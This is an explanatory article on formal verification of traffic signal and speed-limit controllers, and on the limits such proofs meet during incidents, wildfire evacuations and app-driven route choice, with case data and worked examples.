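Some rules depend on history. To check that every long queue is followed by a short one, the controller must record whether a short queue is still due. Standard software turns the specification into a Rabin automaton, a small machine whose modes store this information. The finished controller is a pair of lookup tables, one giving the signal setting for each combination of box and mode, and the other giving the next mode.

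The controller's action depends only on which box the network is in, so it can work with rough queue measurements. But if the boundary between two boxes is at 30 vehicles and a detector reports a queue of 32 as 29, the controller looks up the wrong entry and the proof no longer applies.

A checker could also use the same list of transitions on somebody else's controller, including a trained neural network. It would need every signal setting that the network might choose within each box. If a box covered queues of 15 to 20 vehicles and the network switched settings at 17, the checker would have to allow for both settings throughout the box.

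### The five-link case study

Coogan and colleagues' main test has five links, three signals and steps of 15 seconds. The central signal lets traffic out of either link 1 or links 4 and 5. This traffic flows into links 2 and 3, each of which has its own signal at the far end. Every link has room for 40 vehicles and can release 20 per step. The controller has to satisfy four rules:

- The left signal is red infinitely often.
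- The right signal is red infinitely often.
- Eventually, links 1, 4 and 5 have at most 30 vehicles each, and this stays true forever.
- Whenever link 2 or link 3 has more than 30 vehicles, both later have at most 10 at the same time.

The red-light rules give cross streets outside the model a turn, but they set no maximum wait, so a signal that turned red only once a day would satisfy them.

Six ranges each for links 1, 4 and 5, and four each for links 2 and 3, give 6³ × 4² = 3,456 boxes. An ordinary laptop found the transitions in 35 seconds. Each combination of box and signal setting has an average of 73.9 possible next boxes. The rules about red lights require the controller to remember which of the eight signal settings it used last, so the final model has 3,456 × 8 = 27,648 states. Solving the game took 43 minutes and produced a controller that works from any starting state.

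For comparison, Coogan and colleagues simulated a fixed cycle of four steps with the same arrivals and starting queues. The fixed cycle broke the rule about links 1, 4 and 5 because it couldn't respond to the arrivals. Both simulations used the equations from the proof, so the comparison doesn't show how well those equations describe a real junction.

The result depends heavily on the model's limits on arrivals. In each step, up to 15 vehicles can arrive on link 1, or up to 15 on each of links 4 and 5, but never on both sides in the same step. A step's arrivals therefore need at most three-quarters (15/20) of a step of green at the central signal. If both sides could receive 15 vehicles in every step, they would need one and a half steps of green per step, and no controller could satisfy the rule.

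The model also treats all vehicles alike. A link with room for 40 cars holds fewer vehicles if some are lorries, so a certifier would have to set the limit for the largest likely share of lorries.

### Why the number of boxes limits the network

With five ranges for each link, a ten-link network has 5¹⁰, or about 10 million, boxes, and a twenty-link network has about 95 trillion. Each additional two-way signal doubles the number of signal settings.

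Boxes of uneven size help because a nearly empty network doesn't need fine divisions. In their earlier paper, Coogan and colleagues covered a ten-link corridor with only 408 boxes, where a regular grid with four ranges per link would have needed more than a million. Finding the transitions took 22 seconds, and constructing the controller took another 46 minutes.

*A Benchmark Problem in Transportation Networks* (Coogan and Arcak, 2018) puts the practical limit at around ten links. Its benchmark divides a motorway into one-mile links and gives each on-ramp its own link, so nine links represent five miles of motorway with four metered ramps, whereas a city has thousands of links.

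One way around this limit is to divide the network into districts and write a separate proof for each. *Towards Formalization and Monitoring of Microscopic Traffic Parameters Using Temporal Logic* (Nour and Zaki, 2021) reviews work by Kim and colleagues that does this with contracts. The contracts require each district to accept a certain flow from its neighbours and limit the flow it sends them. If every district meets its contract, the separate proofs combine into one for the whole network.

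*Formal Synthesis of Control Strategies for Positive Monotone Systems* (Sadraddini and Belta, 2017) avoids boxes by restricting the network to states in which no link is full enough to block another. The last row of the sign table then has no effect, so the system is fully monotone. A plan that works for the heaviest arrivals and the longest permitted starting queues therefore works for all lighter traffic, and the computer has to check only that worst case.

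Suppose two roads meet at a signal. Up to five vehicles arrive on each road per step, and a green light can release up to 12. The queues start at 10 and 5. If the first road gets the green light, the queues become at most 5 and 10. If the second road gets the next one, they return to at most 10 and 5. A controller that keeps alternating the green light this way keeps both queues at 10 or below indefinitely and needs no detectors.

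This method can handle larger networks, but only with rules that favour shorter queues. It also gives no guarantee once a crash or a surge has blocked a junction, because the network is then outside the permitted states.

### Proving that drivers can meet a speed limit

A second group of proofs uses hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden decisions. A car's position changes continuously, while a traffic centre can change the speed limit at any moment. *Towards Formal Verification of Freeway Traffic Control* (Mitsch, Loos and Platzer, 2012) models one car on a straight road and proves its results in KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems.

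The traffic centre must not impose a limit so close to the car that the driver can't slow down in time. The minimum distance is

$$\frac{v_c^2 - v_{sl}^2}{2b} + \left(\frac{A}{b} + 1\right)\left(\frac{A}{2}\varepsilon^2 + \varepsilon v_c\right)$$

where v_c is the car's speed, v_sl the new limit, b the braking rate and A the maximum acceleration. The longest possible delay, ε, includes communication, computing and the driver's reaction. The first term is the distance needed to brake. The second allows for a driver who accelerates as hard as possible until the message arrives and then has to lose the extra speed.

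For a limit that drops from 100 to 60 km/h, with a delay of 2 seconds, acceleration of 1 m/s² and braking of 2 m/s², the distance is about 210 metres. With braking of only 1 m/s², it is about 360 metres. The centre therefore has to plan for the weakest braking it expects.

The formula can also show that a sensor is inadequate. A car that reads speed-limit signs with a camera needs just over 26 metres to slow comfortably from 60 to 50 km/h. Mitsch and colleagues calculate that in one published system, a half-metre sign at that distance would be only 12 pixels wide, smaller than any of the signs used to evaluate the system, which were 15 to 45 pixels wide.

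When an incident moves towards the car, as the tail of a growing queue does, the required distance increases by a factor of 1 + v_i/v_min, where v_i is the incident's speed and v_min is the lowest speed at which cars may travel. For a tail moving at 20 km/h and a minimum speed of 60 km/h, the required distance rises from 210 to 280 metres. Because the model assumes a minimum speed, it covers the approach to a queue but not driving inside one.

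Proving the theorem revealed a flaw in the design. Once a car was close to an incident, the centre could keep issuing new limits, each nearer to the car than the last. Mitsch and colleagues fixed this by recording which cars the centre had already alerted. The final proof took 11,758 automatic steps and 453 manual ones.

The theorem assumes that the car doesn't deliberately break the speed limit. It shows that a driver who wants to comply always has room to do so. This matters because drivers can't obey an impossible limit, but it doesn't predict how many will slow down. The proof also relies on a separate system, such as adaptive cruise control, to avoid collisions with other cars, and it omits lane changes and ramps.

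### Networks built from verified parts

*Verified Traffic Networks* (Müller, Mitsch and Platzer, 2015) extends this approach to whole networks by verifying three standard parts once (a traffic light, a merge and a split) and then connecting them. Each part has a contract guaranteeing that if the inflow stays below a stated maximum, the queue fits in the available space for a stated time.

Müller and colleagues prove that two safe parts of a network are also safe in combination if the maximum outflow of one doesn't exceed the maximum inflow of the next. Checking a large network then means comparing pairs of numbers, which is much easier than counting boxes.

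For a traffic light with equal red and green periods of length T_c, the queue stays within the available space for a time T if that space is at least

$$\max\left\{T_c\, i,\; T i - \max\left(0,\; o\,\frac{T - T_c}{2}\right)\right\}$$

where i is the maximum inflow and o the outflow during green. The guarantee can last forever only if o is at least 2i, because the light is green half the time. With one-minute periods and an outflow of 1,800 vehicles an hour, an inflow of 900 needs room for 15 vehicles, however long the guarantee lasts. An inflow of 1,000 needs room for 115 vehicles after one hour, and more after that.

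The model assumes that traffic leaves at the full rate as soon as the light turns green, but Lighthill and Whitham say drivers lose 5 to 10 seconds. Including that loss lowers the highest inflow at which the guarantee can be permanent from 900 to between 750 and 825 vehicles an hour, so a network that passes the check could still overflow.

Müller and colleagues make no assumption about how drivers divide between the two exits, so the proportion can take any value and change at any time. A permanent guarantee therefore requires each exit to be able to carry the entire inflow. If 1,000 vehicles an hour arrive and each exit can carry 800, all the drivers may choose the same exit, so a guarantee for even one hour requires room for 200 queued vehicles. An even split would cause no queue.

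The merge is even more demanding because the basic model has no rule for taking turns, so a safety guarantee for either road must hold even if the other gets all the outflow. A road with an inflow of 600 vehicles an hour needs room for 100 vehicles to be safe for ten minutes, and no amount of room is enough forever. Guaranteeing each road a minimum share of the outflow solves this problem.

The method doesn't handle networks in which traffic can return to an earlier part, so an operator has to analyse separate paths through such networks. It also assumes that all vehicles are the same size and that drivers behave the same way in congestion as in free-flowing traffic.

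Theorem provers can also check the theory beneath these models. Work by Rashid and colleagues, cited in Nour and Zaki's review, defines macroscopic traffic quantities in higher-order logic, a formal language that can express statements about all functions of a given kind. A computer can then check a derivation for every possible speed-density curve at once. This would catch algebra mistakes, but only traffic data can show whether a particular curve is right.

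### The max-pressure theorem

Pravin Varaiya proved in 2013 that a simple signal rule, called max-pressure control, can keep the queues in a whole network stable even though each junction acts on its own. For vehicles on link ℓ that are waiting to enter link m, the pressure is

$$w_{\ell m} = x_{\ell m} - \sum_p \beta_{mp}\, x_{mp}$$

The first term is the number of vehicles waiting to make that movement. The second is the average queue they will join on link m, weighted by the turn ratios. At each step, the signal multiplies each movement's pressure by the rate at which a green light would serve it, totals these products separately for each possible setting, and uses the setting with the highest total.

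Suppose 20 vehicles are waiting to go north, where the average queue ahead is 15, and 12 are waiting to go east, where the average is 2. The pressures are 20 − 15 = 5 and 12 − 2 = 10. If vehicles would clear at the same rate in either direction, the controller gives the green light to the eastbound traffic, although that queue is shorter, because northbound vehicles would join another long queue.

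The theorem concerns any pattern of demand that some timing plan could serve with capacity to spare. For such demand, max-pressure control keeps the long-run average queue finite, without knowing how many vehicles will arrive. The proof follows V, the sum of the squares of all the queues, and shows that its expected change in one step satisfies

$$E[V(t+1) - V(t)] \le K - \varepsilon \sum x(t)$$

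where K depends on how variable the traffic is, and ε on the spare capacity. When the queues are long, the right side is negative, so they tend to shrink. Since V can't fall below zero, the average total queue can't exceed K/ε in the long run. Halving the spare capacity doubles this limit.

The theorem assumes that arrivals vary randomly around a fixed average, that average turn ratios and service rates are fixed and known, and that the controller can measure the queue for each movement. It also assumes that links have unlimited room, as Coogan and colleagues point out. On a real street, a full link can block the junction behind it, and the signal then can't serve the traffic that the proof assumes it will.

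A finite average is also a weaker guarantee than a limit on every queue. A queue that averages 10 vehicles could still contain 40 or more for up to a quarter of the time. The proof for max-pressure control therefore can't show that a queue never reaches the next junction, even though it covers networks of any size.

### What the proofs assume

| Assumption | Synthesis with boxes | Speed-limit proof | Verified parts | Max-pressure control |
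|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrivals | Within set limits at every step | One car | Below a maximum inflow | Random, with a fixed average the signals can serve |
| Turn ratios | Fixed and known | Not modelled | Free to vary | Fixed on average and known |
| Demand and supply | Known curves | Known acceleration, braking and delay | Known outflow whenever there is a queue | Known average service rates |
| Room for queues | Limited | Not modelled | Limited | Unlimited |
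| Compliance | Drivers obey signals | Driver tries to obey the limit | Drivers obey signals | Drivers obey signals |
| Measurements | Correct box | Car's position, with worst-case values for the rest | None while running | Correct queue for each movement |

Driver compliance is a reasonable assumption for red lights but a poor one for speed limits. Limits on arrivals are easy to state, but they have to allow for the traffic from a football match without exceeding what the signals can handle. Fixed turn ratios are a convenient assumption on ordinary days, though a routing app can change the ratios within minutes. The assumption about demand and supply curves is harder to judge, because the capacity drop affects their shape as well as their height.

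### How a capacity drop breaks the bounds

The models behind the box method assume that a link's outflow never falls as the link fills up, unless something further ahead blocks that outflow. A capacity drop violates this assumption.

Coogan and Arcak's benchmark motorway can illustrate the effect. In each 30-second step, half the vehicles on a link leave it, up to 40 vehicles. Three-quarters of those leaving enter the next link, and the rest take an exit. Suppose that a queue forms when a link has more than 80 vehicles, and that the maximum outflow then falls by 10%, to 36 vehicles per step.

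In one example, the box allows between 70 and 100 vehicles on the upstream link. At the lower corner 35 vehicles leave, and at the upper corner 36 leave, so the two-corner calculation finds that at most 27 enter the next link. But with 80 vehicles upstream, 40 leave and 30 enter. If the next link has 60 vehicles, 30 of which leave, and the ramp is closed, the calculation puts that link's count at the next step at no more than 57, when the true maximum is 60.

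The calculation fails because adding vehicles upstream no longer always increases the flow into the next link. Going from 70 to 80 vehicles increases it, but going from 80 to 100 reduces it. The computer can therefore leave out a transition that happens on the road, and a controller that wins the game may still break the specification there.

The verifier can repair the proof with wider bounds, using two demand curves that level off at 40 and 36 vehicles. Neither curve ever falls, so the sign pattern holds for each. To find the highest possible count on a link, the verifier uses the higher curve for vehicles coming in and the lower one for vehicles going out. To find the lowest count, it does the opposite. The guarantee is then valid as long as the true outflow stays between the curves. Sadraddini and Belta similarly note, when discussing disturbances, that overestimating the next state keeps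 their method correct but makes it more conservative.

A major drawback of the repair is that the two curves can count the same vehicles twice. In the worst case for the upstream link, only 36 vehicles leave it, while in the worst case for the next link, 40 vehicles leave the upstream link. Up to three vehicles per step then appear on both links, or up to 360 an hour.

The ramp meter also has to be much stricter. Without a capacity drop, 40 vehicles can leave in each step, so 30 can enter from upstream and 10 from the ramp. With the wider bounds, which allow for a 10% drop, 30 may still enter from upstream but only 36 are certain to leave. The ramp can then admit only 6 if the queue must not grow, a 40% cut. With a 25% drop, the largest in the published measurements, the ramp would have to stay closed. If the specification also limits the queue on the ramp, it may be impossible for any controller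 to satisfy.

A more precise fix gives each bottleneck a yes-or-no variable that records whether a queue has formed. The verifier can then use 40 before a breakdown and 36 afterwards. This doubles the number of boxes for each bottleneck, so five bottlenecks multiply it by 32. Because breakdown is random, the model of the environment must allow one at any flow where it is possible. The controller can therefore guarantee that no queue will form only if it keeps the flow low enough to rule out breakdown.

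## Incidents and evacuations

Conservation of vehicles still holds during a crash or an evacuation, because abandoned cars remain on the road. People drive differently past a wreck or through smoke, which changes fitted parameters such as capacity and free speed, but researchers can measure the change and a verifier can allow for it. Demand is harder to predict. A town of 40,000 people may never have emptied in one morning before, so nobody has data on how many vehicles will set off, or when. A fire can also close roads, which violates the assumption of a fixed network in the proofs about signal controllers.

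### How much capacity an incident removes

The Highway Capacity Manual, the standard American reference, lists the share of capacity that remains while an incident is present. The Federal Highway Administration's *Guide for Highway Capacity and Operations Analysis* reproduces its factors. For a road with three lanes in each direction, they can be set beside measurements by Knoop, Hoogendoorn and Adams (2009), in *Capacity Reductions at Incidents Sites on Motorways*:

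| Incident | Manual | Dutch average | Dutch standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident on the shoulder | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| One lane of three blocked | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Two lanes of three blocked | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Incident on the opposite carriageway | – | 0.69 | 0.08 |

The Dutch shoulder figure is for broken-down cars. Blocking one lane of three would remove a third of the capacity if drivers in the other two drove as usual. The manual's factor implies a loss of about half, and the Dutch average implies a loss of almost two-thirds. Knoop and colleagues calculate that each open lane carried only 54% of its normal flow, whether one lane or two were blocked.

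The study started with more than 55,000 incidents recorded in the first seven months of 2007 and kept 90 that lasted long enough and had a queue upstream with free traffic downstream. Loop detectors measured the flow past each site, and logs from the overhead lane signs showed which lanes were open. For comparison, the study used data from the same place in the ten days before and after, fitting one straight line to free traffic and another to congested traffic, and took the flow where the lines crossed. This flow is the normal outflow from a queue, which is lower than free-flow capacity, so the loss compared with free-flow capacity is larger.

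Choosing only incidents that caused queues could exaggerate the losses, because a severe loss causes a queue even when traffic is light. Knoop and colleagues found this bias negligible for blocked lanes and about 0.05 for shoulder incidents and the opposite carriageway. Only 7% of incidents caused a queue in the opposite direction, so the 0.69 figure applies only to those incidents.

The manual's factors aren't consistently cautious or optimistic. On four-lane American freeways, *Incident Capacity Reduction on Four-lane Freeways Using Real World Data* (2015) found that 70%, 36% and 17% of capacity remained with one, two and three lanes closed, compared with the manual's 58%, 25% and 13%. Some of the figures in common use are also old. One rule of thumb is that blocking one lane of three halves the flow. The National Academies trace it to a study of about 1,150 crashes in Houston between 1969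 and 1971, although a newer estimate of a 45% loss is close to it.

The earlier crash example assumed that 3,000 vehicles an hour could get past the crash, half the road's capacity. At the Dutch average of 0.36 of capacity, only 2,160 could. The total delay would then rise from 375 to about 750 vehicle-hours, and the queue would reach 13 km instead of 8.3 km.

### Drivers who slow down to look

*Microscopic Traffic Behaviour near Incidents*, by Knoop, van Zuylen and Hoogendoorn, investigates why open lanes carry so little traffic near an incident, using helicopter footage of two Dutch incidents on 6 June 2007. In one, a van had rolled over into the strip between the carriageways of the A1 near Apeldoorn. Emergency vehicles blocked an eastbound lane, but a queue also formed in the unobstructed westbound lanes, where drivers sped up again only after passing the point with the best view of the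 van.

The median headway in the three lanes the researchers could analyse ranged from 2.1 to 3.7 seconds, compared with a normal 1.9 or 2.0. In one lane the headways clustered around 2 seconds and 4 seconds, which suggests that some drivers were slightly distracted and others badly. In the car-following model the researchers fitted, drivers took an average of 2.9 to 3.9 seconds to respond, compared with 1.3 in ordinary traffic. The flow per lane at the two sites was 58% to 76% of normal. At Apeldoorn it was almost the same in both directions, at 1,170 vehicles an hour eastbound and 1,230 westbound (counting a lorry as one and a half cars).

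Two incidents on one clear day are too few to supply general parameters, but the westbound queue is hard to explain without driver distraction. Such distraction means that a single crash can reduce capacity on two roads at once. A verifier that lets only one road fail at a time would not account for this, nor would a controller that diverts traffic as if the other carriageway were unaffected.

### How long an incident lasts

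A stalled car may be gone in ten minutes, while a burning lorry can close a road for an afternoon. In October 2020, a car fire in the early hours jammed the southbound lanes of Interstate 5 in Orange County, California, for 207 minutes (Ronchi, Wahlqvist and colleagues, 2023, *WUI-NITY 3*).

Duration matters so much because delay grows with its square. If D is the demand, q the flow past the incident, C the capacity after clearance and T the duration, the total delay is

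$$W = \frac{(D - q)(C - q)}{2(C - D)}\,T^2$$

The number of delayed vehicles grows in proportion to T, and so does the time they take to clear.

Suppose incident durations follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 30 minutes, and about two-thirds of incidents last between 15 minutes and an hour. With a demand of 4,500 and the Dutch average remaining capacity, the delay is about 190 vehicle-hours for a 15-minute incident and 3,000 for a one-hour incident, a sixteenfold range. If the duration is fixed at 30 minutes and the remaining capacity varies by one standard deviation in each direction, the delay ranges only from 375 to 1,240 vehicle-hours. On these assumptions, duration contributes much more uncertainty than capacity.

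A forecast based on the median duration would also be too low on average. The mean of T² in this distribution is 2.6 times the square of the median, so the average delay is about 1,960 vehicle-hours instead of 750. This calculation overstates the longest delays, because some drivers would turn off and the rush hour would end. Waiting doesn't improve the forecast much. Half the incidents still blocking the road after 30 minutes will last at least another 18 minutes, and half of those still blocking it after an hour will last at least another 20.

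How long the queue lasts also depends on what the emergency services do. Knoop and colleagues simulated an incident in which a crash blocked one lane and crews closed a second to work safely, then moved the wreck to the shoulder. Each minute cut from the two-lane closure shortened the queue's duration by about three minutes and saved about 100 vehicle-hours.

A verifier can still bound how fast the queue grows without knowing how long the incident will last or how much capacity remains. In the worst case, the crash blocks every lane and the traffic behind it stops at the jam density of 360 vehicles per kilometre. If no more than 4,500 vehicles an hour arrive, the tail of the queue moves upstream at most at 4,500/(360 − 45) = 14.3 km/h, so it takes at least 25 minutes to reach a junction 6 km away. This bound requires only conservation of vehicles, a maximum arrival rate, the free speed and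 the jam density. The bound gives the minimum time available for a controller to respond, but not the time when the road will clear.

### Who leaves, when and where to

An evacuation model has to estimate demand before it can simulate any traffic. A simple version gives the number of vehicles that have set off by time t as

$$A(t) = H\,p\,c\,F(t)$$

where H is the number of households, p the share that leave, c the number of vehicles each one takes, and F(t) the share of leavers who have already gone. F usually follows an S-shaped curve, with a few early departures, a rush and some stragglers. The model then assigns each vehicle a destination and a route, which drivers may change on the way, sometimes because an app tells them to.

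A hypothetical town has 12,500 households and four exits that can each carry 1,500 vehicles an hour. If 80% of households leave in two vehicles each, getting all 20,000 vehicles out takes at least 3 hours and 20 minutes. If they average 1.5 vehicles each, there are 15,000 vehicles and the minimum is 2 hours and 30 minutes. Ronchi and colleagues note that evacuees also bring caravans, campers and boat trailers, which take up more road than a car.

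The timing of departures matters as much as the total. If the 20,000 vehicles leave evenly over five hours, 4,000 set off each hour and no queue forms. If they leave evenly over two hours, 10,000 set off each hour, and 8,000 are still waiting when the two hours end. Even bumper to bumper, the 2,000 vehicles waiting for each exit would fill about 17 km of a single lane. Queues that long spread through the town's streets and block people heading for other exits.

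*WUI-NITY 3* describes a simulator that links wildfire spread, people's decisions and traffic, so that demand and the available roads can change as the fire moves. Its developers say suitable data for testing such models are scarce. Surveys after past fires give some idea of p and F, but the respondents lived in other towns and received different warnings.

Evacuation orders are also a poor guide to who will leave. Before Hurricane Rita in 2005, far more people left the Houston area than officials had ordered to leave, and the motorways filled with drivers whom a model based on the orders would not have predicted.

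### Freeway data from three wildfires

California's freeway detectors kept recording during several evacuations. *Traffic dynamics during the 2019 Kincade wildfire evacuation* (Rohaert, Kuligowski and colleagues, 2023) compared 69,116 data points from 24 locations with ordinary traffic. Drivers were about 3.5 km/h slower than on ordinary days at the same density, in both light and heavy traffic, and capacity was about 5% lower. Vehicles were longer on average than usual, so trailers and campers may explain part of the lost capacity.

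*WUI-NITY 3* reports little change in speed for the Glass fire of 2020. Fitting a triangular diagram to the data gives a capacity of about 1,440 vehicles an hour per lane for routine traffic and 1,380 for the evacuation, a fall of 4%. US Highway 101 ran through the evacuation zones during the Kincade fire but only passed near them during the Glass fire, so Ronchi and colleagues think ordinary traffic diluted the effect.

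Janfeshanaraghi, Rohaert and colleagues found a larger change during the Silverado fire, also in 2020, when speeds on Interstate 5 fell by 7.5 km/h. The triangular fits in *WUI-NITY 3* imply that capacity fell by 12%, from about 1,640 to 1,450 vehicles an hour per lane. Daily traffic was about 4% lower than in the two preceding weeks, even though officials had ordered some 90,800 people to leave. A model that added evacuees to normal traffic would have predicted an increase.

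A verifier could cover changes of this size with a capacity margin of 15%. But the data contain very little heavy congestion. In the Glass fire data, 98.6% of points had a density below 20 vehicles per kilometre per lane. The triangular fit for the Silverado evacuation gave a jam density of 137 million vehicles per kilometre, which shows that the data contained almost no information about the congested branch.

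These studies also cover only roads that stayed open. During the Silverado fire, authorities closed parts of three state highways nearer the flames, so usable data came only from the interstates. The 5% and 12% reductions don't describe a two-lane road with fire on both sides. Drivers may slow down further in smoke, as they did in a virtual-reality experiment that Ronchi and colleagues cite.

*Evacuation traffic dynamics* reports that traffic flow during evacuations reached a maximum and then dropped to a lower rate that the road could sustain for several hours. It recommends basing plans on flows measured in evacuations instead of traditional capacity estimates. The sustained rate is the relevant one for a town that takes many hours to empty.

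### Paradise, 2018

The Camp Fire in northern California killed 85 people and forced about 40,000 to leave the communities of Concow, Paradise and Magalia. *A Case Study of the Camp Fire* (Maranghides, Link and colleagues, 2023) reconstructed the evacuation from more than 2,600 observations, using radio logs, photographs, videos and interviews with first responders.

Paradise had planned to evacuate a few zones at a time, and had practised part of the plan two years earlier. On 8 November, the first spot fire in the town started at 7:49 a.m. The order to evacuate the whole town followed at 8:03, when many people were already driving to work or taking children to school. By 8:30 there were at least 30 spot fires, and one of the main exit roads was gridlocked. A drive that normally took 25 minutes took several hours. Most of the evacuation took place between 8:00 a.m. and 2:15 p.m.

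Fire closed at least two of Paradise's four main exit roads at once for 68% of that period. Drivers abandoned more than 230 vehicles on the main routes, and almost 60% of the vehicles burned. At about 2 p.m., a crew had to push cars and trailers aside by hand at one junction to get through to Magalia.

Police reversed the inbound lanes on the busiest exit, as they had practised, and by 10:15 a.m. every lane there carried traffic out of town. This increased the road's capacity but moved the bottleneck. Traffic jams on the highways around the city of Chico, some more than 15 km away, slowed the evacuation. A model that ended at the town boundary would have overestimated the benefit of reversing the lanes.

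Caltrans (2021), the state's transport department, acknowledges that recent road improvements had reduced capacity on a primary evacuation route and caused significant delay. A model calibrated before those improvements could have fitted its data perfectly and still overestimated the road's capacity.

In Concow, fire was a bigger problem than heavy traffic. It blocked the only road out, which was free of traffic further south. People who had gathered in a meadow waited until about 10 a.m. for crews to escort them out. Their departure time depended on the fire, so nobody could have predicted it from an estimate of road capacity.

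### Los Angeles, 2025

Two fires that started on 7 January 2025 show that the timing of an evacuation order can be a poor predictor of when evacuation traffic begins. In Pacific Palisades, the streets were gridlocked at least 40 minutes before the first widespread order, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). Haskell (2026) reports in *Chaotic evacuation, traffic control during Palisades Fire was a 'huge miss'* that thousands of residents had left at the same time, bringing the two main routes, Sunset Boulevard and Pacific Coast Highway, to a standstill. Police and firefighters told some drivers to get out and run, and the abandoned cars blocked the emergency services.

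The Eaton fire ignited at 6:18 p.m., but part of Altadena received its first evacuation order more than nine hours later, at 3:25 a.m. *Wildfire Evacuation Analysis Using Facebook Data* (2026) places 15 of the 17 deaths it counts for the fire in that area. An Associated Press analysis, reported by Carrier Management (2025), found that orders for some neighbourhoods came long after houses had burned down.

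A demand model that starts its S-curve at the official order would therefore have started too late in Pacific Palisades. In Altadena, it would have shown people still at home while their houses burned, and no single delay parameter would fit both places.

The official reviews mostly examine the warnings and the people who issued them. The independent review for Los Angeles County (2025) found that the county's evacuation policies were outdated, unclear and contradictory, and that its emergency office had too few staff. CTIF's *Lack of coordination led to evacuation delays and chaos during Palisades fire* summarises a Los Angeles police report, which describes police and firefighters struggling to synchronise orders and manage traffic while their radios failed. FireRescue1 adds that officers were slow to arrive because they had far to travel, and that they stopped knocking on doors because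 they lacked protective equipment. An evacuation model that assumes prompt orders and an officer at every major junction would have missed these problems, even if its fundamental diagrams were accurate.

### A bound on clearance time

Planners could respond to this uncertainty by assuming more vehicles than they expect and less capacity than they have measured, then dividing the number of vehicles by the capacity. Whether this is enough depends on what they want to prove.

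Take any set of roads that everyone has to cross to reach safety. If N vehicles are behind those roads and their combined capacity is C, conservation requires

$$T \ge \frac{N}{C}$$

where T is the clearance time. This is a minimum, and the set of roads that gives the largest value of N/C gives the strongest result. With an optimistic C and a low estimate of N, it can prove that a deadline is impossible. It can't prove that a deadline is achievable, because traffic may move more slowly than the roads allow.

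That proof needs an upper limit. Suppose the last vehicle joins the queue for its exit at time t₀, N_i vehicles use exit i, and the exit never serves fewer than c_i vehicles an hour while anyone is waiting. Then

$$T \le t_0 + \max_i \frac{N_i}{c_i}$$

In the example town, a cautious planner might assume that every household leaves in two vehicles, which makes 25,000, and that each exit carries 10% less than normal, or 1,350 vehicles an hour. If everyone has joined a queue within an hour and the traffic divides evenly, the town is empty after 5.6 hours. Each row below adds one complication to this already cautious case:

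| Complication | Upper limit on clearance time |
|---|---|
| None | 5.6 hours |
| Two of the four exits are closed 68% of the time | 8.0 hours |
| 40% of drivers choose the same exit | 8.4 hours |
| All exits lead to a junction that handles 3,000 vehicles an hour | 9.3 hours |
| One neighbourhood gets its order nine hours late | More than 9 hours |
| All exits close and stay closed | No limit |

(The row for closed exits assumes that drivers spread evenly over whichever exits are open.)

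Conservative parameters cover slower driving and lower capacity quite well, but they don't cover these complications unless someone explicitly includes them. A 10% margin on capacity, for example, doesn't protect against a closed road. The complications also tend to occur together. If each of four exits were closed 10% of the time, independently of the others, two or more would be closed at once about 5% of the time. In Paradise, two or more were closed 68% of the time, because the fire that made everybody leave also closed the roads.

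The planner can instead assume something much worse, such as only one exit being open throughout. The evacuation then takes at most 19.5 hours, as long as at least one exit stays open and the roads leading to it don't jam. That guarantee could be useful for a coastal town with two days' warning of a hurricane. It would not help in a fire like the one in Paradise, where the main front reached the eastern edge of town about 40 minutes after the first spot fires. Even the most optimistic estimate for the example town is two and a half hours, and since this is a lower bound, no signal plan, speed limit or routing system could get everybody out in time.

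When people can't leave, the specification has to change. NIST, the US standards institute, introduced temporary fire refuge areas for this situation in its 2025 guidance. First responders to the Camp Fire improvised 31 of them, mostly in car parks and on roads, and sheltered at least 1,200 people there. Maranghides and colleagues report that responders also deliberately filled road space in areas that weren't burning, to keep drivers away from the flames. If a controller were judged only on how many vehicles had left town, these life-saving decisions would count as failures.

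A better rule would require everyone to be either outside the danger area or in a refuge by the deadline. A verifier would then need to know how many vehicles each refuge can hold and how many can reach it in time. The car parks used in the Camp Fire held between 3 and 550 vehicles each. Ten of the largest size would hold 5,500, less than a quarter of the 25,000 in the cautious estimate. Most people in the example town would therefore still depend on the roads.

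## Routing apps and the traffic they change

The traffic on each road depends on which routes drivers choose, both in an evacuation and on an ordinary morning. Navigation apps now influence many of those choices. An app recommends the quickest route, but if enough drivers take it, that route slows down. Predicting the resulting traffic requires a theory of how drivers choose routes as well as a theory of how traffic flows.

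### User equilibrium and system optimum

Most theories of route choice start from a principle that John Wardrop published in 1952. A pattern of route choices is a user equilibrium if no driver can save time by switching routes. All the routes in use between two places then take equally long, and no unused route is quicker. A system optimum is a pattern with the lowest total travel time for all drivers.

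The two can differ because drivers don't experience the delay they cause others. Suppose a road takes n/100 minutes when n drivers use it. With 2,000 drivers, the trip takes 20 minutes. One more driver adds only 0.01 minutes to each trip, but that adds up to 20 minutes across the other 2,000 drivers, and the newcomer has no reason to consider it.

Both patterns are solutions to minimisation problems, so a computer can find them. If f is the flow on a road e and c is its travel time, the user equilibrium minimises the left-hand sum and the system optimum minimises the right-hand one:

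$$\sum_e \int_0^{f_e} c_e(z)\,dz \qquad\qquad \sum_e f_e\, c_e(f_e)$$

### Braess's paradox

In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that a new road can make every driver's trip longer. In a common version of his example, 4,000 drivers travel from a suburb to a city. The northern route starts with a narrow bridge, which takes n/100 minutes to cross if n drivers use it, and continues on a wide road that always takes 45 minutes. The southern route starts with a 45-minute wide road and ends with its own narrow bridge.

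In the user equilibrium, 2,000 drivers take each route, and the trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. The city then opens a short free link from the far end of the northern bridge to the near end of the southern one. The first driver to try it crosses both bridges in 20 + 20 = 40 minutes, so others follow. Once all 4,000 drivers use the link, each bridge takes 40 minutes and the trip takes 80. Nobody goes back to a wide road, because that trip would now take 85 minutes.

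The link could have helped slightly, since total travel time is lowest when 500 drivers use it. Those drivers take 45 minutes, the other 3,500 take 67.5, and the average is 64.7. This pattern isn't stable, because each of the 3,500 could save time by switching to the link.

*Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information* (Bittihn and Schadschneider, 2020) points out that Braess defined the optimum differently, as the traffic pattern in which the longest trip is as short as possible. By that definition, nobody should use the link. A specification for a routing system has to choose between these definitions, because a rule about average time would allow the system to delay 3,500 people by two and a half minutes so that 500 could save 20 minutes.

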